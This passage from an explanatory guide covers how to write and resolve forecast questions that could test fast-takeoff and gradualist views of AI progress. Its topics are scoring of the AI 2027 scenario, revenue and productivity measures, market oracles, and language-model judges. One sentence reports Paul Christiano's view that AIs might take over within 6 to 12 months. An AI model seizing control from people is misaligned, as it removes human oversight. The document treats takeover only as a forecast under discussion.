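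They put the overall pace at about 65%. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of lasting through 2027.

The 65% depends on how the authors combined the predictions. They grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so the authors thought counting each prediction separately would give computing power too much weight. Their choice was reasonable and made them look worse, but they made it after seeing the results.

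The time horizon has two scores because the published graph contained a mistake. Actual progress kept up with a typical path from the model but not with the steeper curve on the graph. In August 2025, a reader in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) had understandably relied on the incorrect curve. The reader compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with the four hours that the curve showed for the end of the year, and called the gap strong evidence against the model.

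Even the SWE-bench result is open to interpretation. Lifland and Kokotajlo started from a score of 72%, so the rise to 74.5% was only 19% of the predicted rise to 85%. Another commenter in the same discussion said the best score at the time of publication was about 64%, which would make the actual rise half of the predicted one. *Checking in on AI-2027* listed the model that scored 74.5% at 80%, and called a later model's 82% remarkably close to the prediction. Companies sometimes publish a second, higher score for runs with extra computing power, which may explain the gap between 74.5% and 80%.

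### What the 17% meant

A few months after the scoring, Steve Newman, who co-wrote CSET's workshop report, argued on his blog Second Thoughts that the speedup of AI research was the most important part of the *AI 2027* forecast. He wrote that the speedup was "only 17% of what they'd predicted at this point". A shortfall that large would count heavily against the scenario's central idea.

Kokotajlo replied that the speedup had been growing at about the expected rate, but from a lower starting point. He and his coauthors wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its first trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. They later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

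An example shows how much this matters. The 1.5 below comes from the scenario, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.26 | 1.50 | 0.24 |
| New estimate for 2026, old one for 2025 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| New estimates for both years | 1.06 | 1.30 | 0.24 |

The speedup has grown at 17% of the predicted pace if measured from the old starting value, and at 100% if measured from the new one. The speedup of 1.30 is also 87% of the scenario's 1.50. All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things.

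Lifland also replied, and described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted. In his own scoring, however, 17% means about one sixth of the predicted pace, or 83% slower. He explained that he and Kokotajlo had compared a new estimate for February 2026 with their unrevised one for April 2025, and hadn't been sure how best to handle the change. Newman corrected his post. All three men were knowledgeable and trying to be fair, but they described the same number in three different ways.

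A forecast question can avoid this by fixing the starting value in its text or by asking only about the final level. But if the authors had bet on the level, with a speedup of 1.5 by early 2026, they would have lost even if their theory of how AI accelerates research was right.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a new score of 70–90%. It had dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the disappointing SWE-bench result, and about computing power in late 2025. It had also begun to estimate the speedup separately for public models and companies' internal models. The worst miss was now on a survey of how much the public cared about AI, and the project wondered whether it had chosen a bad survey. That may be so, but a critic could make the same objection to any measure that had favoured the project.

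These percentages also don't show which camp is winning, because no gradualist published a rival set of numbers in April 2025. If a gradualist had expected everything to move at 20% of the scenario's pace, 65% would have been closer to the fast-takeoff forecast, but it would have been closer to hers if she had expected 60%.

### Revenue

Revenue measures something both camps care about, because people rarely keep paying for a product they can't use. For years, outsiders relied on news reports and company announcements for these figures, but Newsroom America reports that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public. A listed company has to publish regular accounts, which makes its revenue much easier to verify than a speedup inside its laboratories.

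The question writer still has to specify which revenue figure to use. AI companies usually quote an annualised figure, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew tenfold a year for several years. At that rate, the annualised figure in December is about two and a half times what the company took in during the year. Totals for the whole industry can also count the same money twice. If Microsoft sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and passes $20 on to OpenAI, the industry's revenue is $100 or $120, depending on whether the $20 is counted once or twice.

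*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Revenue was slightly ahead of that scenario in February and, Lifland told Newman, further ahead a few months later. Valuation had been rising at 44% of the predicted pace, then caught up within months. Valuations include investors' hopes for the distant future, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

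OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of around $60 billion. Newman found this impressive for such a young technology but also disappointing, because he thought AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied ought to be earning far more. Lifland took the rapid growth in revenue as a sign that many businesses were adopting AI quickly. High revenue therefore counts against a gradualist who expected slow adoption, but it is weak evidence about whether there will be runaway acceleration in AI research. A question about revenue would be fair to both camps only if each wrote down a figure first.

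### Output, jobs and energy

Neither camp controls the agencies that publish official economic statistics, but these agencies revise their figures. In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It later estimated the fall at more than 8%.

Labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, has two sources of revision because statisticians revise both output and hours. Suppose a question asks whether US productivity will grow by at least 2% in 2028. The first figures show output up 3.0% and hours up 0.6%, so productivity is up about 2.4% and the answer is "yes". A year later, the revised figures are 2.7% and 1.0%, so productivity is up only about 1.7% and the answer is "no". Neither revision is unusually large, but together they change the answer. A 6% threshold would be much safer, because no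 ordinary revision would raise growth from 2.4% to 6%.

A high threshold also helps with the question of what caused the growth. Suppose a forecast question asks whether AI has added at least one percentage point to US growth, and growth rises from 2% to 4%. Of the two extra points, 0.8 come from building data centres, 0.5 from a tax cut and 0.7 from workers who produce more with AI's help. The fast-takeoff camp could count the data centres and get 1.5. A gradualist could argue that buying chips isn't the same as getting anything out of them, and count only 0.7. They could disagree in this way while accepting every figure in the official accounts. In practice they would also disagree about the breakdown, since nobody publishes growth figures separated by cause.

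Changes in employment are even harder to attribute to AI. A company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, or use AI instead of hiring, which counts of lost jobs would miss. Unemployment could rise because of a recession, and construction jobs at data centres could offset office job losses in the totals. The camps also disagree little about employment in the near term, since both groups of authors expected people to be doing most jobs in early 2029.

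The two groups in the 2023 collaboration disagreed sharply about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year, and hardly anything except AI could cause such growth. But in *AI 2027*, the robots and factories that would drive it come only after superintelligence, so even someone who believes the scenario would expect unremarkable growth until then.

World energy use would give the clearest signal, but probably also the latest. If it doubled or halved within a year, the forecasts from METR's pilot survey would give a likelihood ratio of at least 36 to 1 in the experts' favour. If it didn't, the ratio would be only about 1.2 to 1 against them.

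Energy use normally grows by a few percent a year at most, so no revision or economic recovery could be mistaken for a doubling. The question writer would need to specify how to count solar electricity, because statisticians can count a unit of it as one unit of energy or as the roughly two and a half units of fuel that a power station would have burned to make it. But a doubling would require so much new machinery that everyone would notice it without a forecast question. The question should also treat doubling and halving separately, since a war could halve energy use even if AI played no part.

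### Do the camps disagree early enough?

Newman wrote that the two views "do not diverge in their predictions" until strong AGI (AI that can match top humans) arrives. If so, no measure could settle the disagreement until it was too late to matter.

Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could distinguish the views before then, although Newman had spent much of his post trying to do so. Lifland expected plenty of evidence, but thought people would have to look for it carefully and run informative experiments. He worried that they might not change their minds without obvious, conclusive evidence. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and that looking for early evidence was very important. He changed his sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much".

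The measures differ a lot in how early they might help.

| Measure | When the camps' forecasts should separate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on checkable tasks | Perhaps never, since both expect fast growth | The tasks keep changing |
| Tasks that need judgement | Before AI research is fully automated | People have to mark them |
| Speedup of AI research | Before AI research is fully automated | Companies hold the evidence |
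| Revenue | Gradually | Both camps can explain high figures |
| GDP, productivity and jobs | After AI research is fully automated | Revisions and other causes |
| World energy use | Last | The answer comes too late |

METR's assessment of Anthropic was an early test of who was right. Lifland and colleagues wrote that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The result changed their forecasts dramatically. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it also affected people outside the group. Paul Christiano, who had argued for smooth progress in his bet with Yudkowsky, now thought that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Many others remained sceptical.

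This supports Lifland's view that evidence can arrive before strong AGI does. But the result surprised the fast-takeoff camp too. If a gradualist had given it a 1% chance, the likelihood ratio would be at most 4 to 1 in favour of the most aggressive model, and at 3% it would be below 1.4 to 1. Nobody appears to have asked a gradualist for that probability before METR published its figure.

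## Agreeing on sources, fallbacks and judges in advance

Any measure of AI progress can change or disappear before a question's deadline. If the two camps want an answer both will accept, they have to agree beforehand which source to use instead, when to give up on resolving the question, and who decides if the wording doesn't fit what happened.

### Backup sources and annulment rules

Question writers can rank the sources. The judge uses the first source and moves to the second only if the first has published nothing by a set date. Without that condition, a camp that disliked the first source's figure could ask the judge to use the second.

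The writer should also say whether the question is about what a source will publish or about a fact that the source is used to establish, a distinction Metaculus makes. If a source closes or becomes inadequate, Metaculus staff normally try to replace it with an equivalent, unless the question forbids this. For example, if METR stopped measuring time horizons, another laboratory's estimate would be a sensible replacement in a question about AI's abilities, but not in one about METR's own figure.

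In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an AI system wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025. An expert forecaster resolved 100 of them by hand and would have annulled three, all because of missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources for the other two didn't publish the necessary figure. Writers can avoid the second problem by looking up last year's figure in the source before they post the question.

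Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their system's questions need to be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. But their questions ran for less than three months, and the system kept only about one in nine of its drafts. A question about AI in 2030 leaves much more time for problems to arise. Even a question that resolves cleanly may be dull. When Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* tested chatbots on the war in Ukraine, ChatGPT tended to ask about action by the UN, where Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

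Since 2023, Metaculus has had two ways of closing a question without an answer. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened. "Annulled" means that the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't determine how they count.

Metaculus also warns against questions that can resolve "yes" but not "no". For example, a leak could prove that an AI company had secretly automated its research, but nothing could prove that no company had. If the judge annulled the question whenever there was no leak, forecasters would be scored only after a "yes", so they would get the best score by forecasting 100%, whatever they believed. The writer can prevent this by stating that the question resolves "no" if no evidence appears by a certain date.

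### One judge from each camp

A named judge can settle cases the rules don't cover. Kalshi's staff settle its markets and send unclear cases to a review committee (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Metaculus appoints a "Resolution Council" of one or more people for questions it thinks could be among its most important 1%. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement, so camps that care who judges should also name deputies.

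Metaculus's question about the first general AI system can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or, as a fallback, a majority vote of three people, according to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The panel consists of the question's author and two AI experts he picks in good faith. A sceptic could object that the developers would be judging their own work, or that one man picks the whole panel.

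A fairer panel would have one judge from each camp and a third whom those two choose together before anyone makes a forecast. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI question, but its accuracy would depend on whether the camps' judges vote impartially. Suppose each judge gets an unclear case wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of the three would then be wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the camps' judges always vote for their own side, their votes cancel out, and the neutral judge decides alone with a 10% error rate.

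The panel therefore needs judges who are willing to vote against their own camp. To find them, each camp could offer a shortlist for its opponents to pick from. A judge's vote against her own side would also be hard for that side to dismiss, just as Christiano's confirmation of the olympiad result was more convincing than the same claim from Yudkowsky would have been. None of the judges should have a bet on the question.

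### Votes by token holders

In principle, no company or individual controls the UMA votes that settle Polymarket's disputes, and the truth is usually the easiest answer for voters who don't know each other to agree on. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Many disputes are routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because somebody had proposed an answer too early.

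However, a few accounts hold most of UMA's votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest held 45.6% and the 13 largest held over 65%, enough to pass a ruling. Smaller voters may follow a large holder who backs the wrong answer, because UMA penalises people who vote against the result. In June 2026, a $345 million market depended on whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine holders controlled half of the voting power, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026).

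Voters may also have bets on the markets they judge. The Defiant reports that the *Wall Street Journal* found such voters in about one in five disputes. Barron's (2026) found them in 36 of 50 randomly chosen votes, and in all 36 they had sided with their own bets. The figures may differ because the two newspapers covered different periods or matched accounts differently.

People who vote the way they bet aren't necessarily dishonest, since someone who believes the answer is "yes" will bet on "yes" and vote for it. UMA's founder told Barron's that the conflicts of interest were too small to matter, and Polymarket pointed to the penalties for incorrect votes. But the majority decides which votes are incorrect, so the penalties don't help when the majority is wrong.

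Liu and colleagues describe a March 2025 market, with about $7 million of trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. It resolved "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. Manipulation can be very profitable, because shares in the wrong answer become cheap once the truth is clear. Someone who bought a million shares at two cents each would spend $20,000, plus the cost of any votes they had to buy, and collect $1 million if the vote went their way. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

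Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who puts down a deposit appeal a vote by token holders to a more trusted reviewer, who could take tokens from people who voted for a wrong answer. That would deter fraud, but the two camps would still have to agree on the reviewer. They would do better to choose their own panel from the start, since neither has any reason to accept anonymous token holders as authorities on AI.

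### Language models as judges

Researchers have compared language models' rulings with those of people or platforms.

| Who judged | Questions | Rulings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Three models voting separately (Kota) | 1,189 from Kalshi | 83.4% |
| The same models after a debate (Kota) | The same | About 76% |
| The same models, counting only confident, unanimous answers (Kota) | 47% of them | 97.9% |
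| Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 if they disagreed (Bosse and colleagues) | 100 written by AI | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (Wen and colleagues) | 259 disputed on Polymarket | 89.6% |

Kota used small or older models, so newer ones would probably do better. The models' accuracy was above 92% for sport and finance but below 67% for questions about companies, a category that includes many AI questions. The three models made many of the same mistakes, so their combined vote was only one percentage point more accurate than the best single model. Debate reduced their accuracy because models that had been right switched to the wrong answers of more confident models.

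As a precaution, each judge on a human panel could write down a ruling before the panel discusses the question. Kota tested only models, but people can also defer to a confident colleague.

The models rarely annul questions, which is a bigger problem for the camps. In the sample that Bosse and colleagues checked by hand, their system identified only one of the three questions that needed annulling. The Gemini copies on their own wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They also struggled to establish that something obscure had *not* happened, because an empty search proves little. The figure from Wen and colleagues measures only agreement with UMA's votes.

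The human expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question. That is a lot of work for 1,499 questions, but very little for one question meant to settle a long argument. The camps could have a model collect the evidence and people rule on it. They should also avoid using a company's model to judge a question about that company.

### Strict wording or trusted judgement

The best argument for strict wording is that the camps don't have to trust anyone, and written criteria can't be bribed. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one may get a bad score through no fault of their own. Strict rules also let forecasters think about AI rather than the judge's opinions.

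But strict wording can fail to capture what the question's writer intended. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that the organisers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared two winners, although Polymarket's rules allowed only one. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve on a technicality against the answer most people would give.

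Platforms also change the rules while people are forecasting. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by Polymarket question creators, about one for every 120 questions. Most came after the question had entered the settlement system but before anyone had proposed an answer. Metaculus tries to clarify questions early, or only in ways that don't change their meaning, because a late change can hurt people who relied on the original text.

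The best argument for using a judge is that nobody can foresee everything. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet from 2016 about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" and even "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. A judge can also settle a question when nobody has run the required tests. If an AI could clearly pass the Metaculus tests for "weakly general" AI, a trusted panel could say so without waiting for somebody to train it to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game used in one of the tests.

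The judge may be biased or come under pressure. A judge who works in AI may hope for a job at the company she is judging, and one who has spent years predicting slow progress may not want to look foolish.

*Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details at the start and stating principles with a procedure for settling the details later, and it recommends choosing the balance openly. For camps that distrust each other, the question's text should decide everything it clearly covers, even if the result seems silly. Judges should step in only when a source has failed or the text gives no answer, and they should state in writing which gap they are filling. A silly result will do little harm if the camps have agreed beforehand that it wouldn't change their minds.

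### Sorting borderline cases before forecasting

The camps can find many of the silly results in advance by inventing them:

1. Each camp writes about ten outcomes that only just meet the criteria or only just miss them.
2. Members of both camps separately mark each outcome "yes", "no" or "annul", using only the text.
3. They also mark whether that ruling would change their view of the larger argument.
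4. If the camps disagree about a ruling, the writer rewords the question. Everyone then marks the old cases again, along with some new ones.
5. When they agree, they make their forecasts and write down how much a "yes" or a "no" would change their minds.

The order is important. Once people have made forecasts, they have a reason to prefer the reading that helps them.

*Best practices for question writing* lists common faults that can suggest cases. The faults include vague terms, missing conditions, "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways". For an AI question, a trivial pathway might be a company passing a test with a program that does nothing else.

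Twenty cases are much more likely than five to expose a fault in the wording. If the fault shows up in one of every ten outcomes people invent, five cases have a 41% chance of including one that reveals it, and 20 have an 88% chance. A language model could supply more cases with little effort. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and it can't reveal an outcome that neither camp can imagine.

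### A worked example

The question below is an example written for this reference, and its forecasts and outcomes are fictional. It starts as the claim that "AI will sharply raise US productivity by 2030."

A gradualist would object that "sharply" could mean anything, and that the fast-takeoff camp could credit AI with growth that had other causes. Someone in the fast-takeoff camp would object that official statistics may miss services that AI provides for free, and that 2030 may be too early because robots and factories come late in her scenario.

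An improved version might ask whether output per hour will grow by at least 5% in any single year. One camp then imagines a recession that closes many restaurants and shops, where output per hour is low. The national average rises by 5%, although nobody is working faster. Both camps agree that the answer would be "yes" as the question is worded, but neither would learn anything about AI from it. The writer therefore changes the question to ask about growth over four years.

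| Part | Final text |
|---|---|
| Headline | Will US output per hour be at least 17% higher in 2030 than in 2026? |
| Series | The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) index of labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector, annual averages |
| Threshold | The 2030 figure divided by the 2026 figure is 1.17 or more, without rounding |
| Data vintage | Take both figures from the latest data available on 30 June 2031, and ignore later revisions. If the 2030 figure isn't out by then, use the first release that includes it |
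| Fallback | If BLS has dropped the series, use its official replacement. If there is none, divide the Bureau of Economic Analysis's real output for the same sector by BLS's hours worked |
| Annulment | No official figures allow the calculation by 31 December 2031 |
| Judges | One from each camp and a third whom they choose together, each with a named deputy. They rule by majority, only on whether a fallback applies and how to use it |

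The headline contains no claim that isn't in the criteria, as Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires. It doesn't mention AI, because no official series separates AI's contribution from everything else. The 17% threshold helps separate it by requiring growth of about 4% a year for four years. US productivity has usually grown by about 2% a year, or 8% over four years, and even the 3% a year of the internet boom would come to less than 13%.

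Both figures must come from the same release because BLS sometimes changes the base year of its index. Dividing a figure that uses the new base year by one that uses the old could give a meaningless result.

The linked conditional question is, "If METR reports by the end of 2028 that an AI does open-ended, month-long research projects at least as well as human experts, will the productivity question resolve 'yes'?" A second version covers the case where METR doesn't report this by then. Only the version whose condition comes true gets a score. If METR closes, the three judges choose another evaluator.

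| | Fast-takeoff camp | Gradualist camp |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the research test | 50% | 20% |
| Productivity "yes" if it passes | 45% | 7% |
| Productivity "yes" if it doesn't | 5% | 2% |
| Productivity "yes" overall | 25% | 3% |

Without the conditional question, a "no" on productivity would favour the gradualists by about 1.3 to 1. If AI never passes the research test, both camps expect a "no" on productivity, so that result would be almost no evidence for either. If AI does pass and productivity still grows slowly, the slow growth would favour the gradualists by about 1.7 to 1. The research test itself would have favoured the fast-takeoff camp by 2.5 to 1, so each camp would have been right about one of the two questions.

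Before the data arrive, both camps also write down how each result would change their views. Suppose the gradualists think there is a 10% chance that the fast-takeoff view is right, and say they would raise this to 45% if the productivity question resolves "yes". To be coherent, they must lower it to about 9% if the question resolves "no". If the fast-takeoff camp is 80% sure of its own view and would rise to 95% after a "yes", it must fall to 75% after a "no".

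Here is how the final text handles four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The data show a rise of 17.6% in June 2031, which BLS revises to 16.4% in September | "Yes", because later revisions don't count |
| Productivity grows by 2% in three of the years and jumps by 5% in a recession year | "No", because the total is 11.4% |
| BLS drops the series in 2029 without a replacement, and the fallback calculation gives 19% | "Yes", once the judges confirm that the fallback applies |
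| Productivity grows by 2% a year until 2029, then by 10% in 2030 | "No", because the total is 16.7% |

The fourth ruling is clear but unsatisfying, because growth of 10% in one year would be extraordinary and the fast-takeoff camp could reasonably say that its explosion had begun. Returning to a single-year threshold would bring back the problem with recessions. The camps could instead add a second question with a deadline in 2032, or agree in step 3 that a "no" of this kind wouldn't count against the fast-takeoff view.

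The question still can't show that AI caused a rise, although 17% would leave few other explanations. It also leaves out government, farms and most non-profit organisations, including state schools and many hospitals. Gradualists expect adoption to be especially slow there, so the series could rise quickly while much of what they predicted was still true. If people replace paid legal advice with a free chatbot, measured output could even fall. The research test would miss an AI that a company kept secret.
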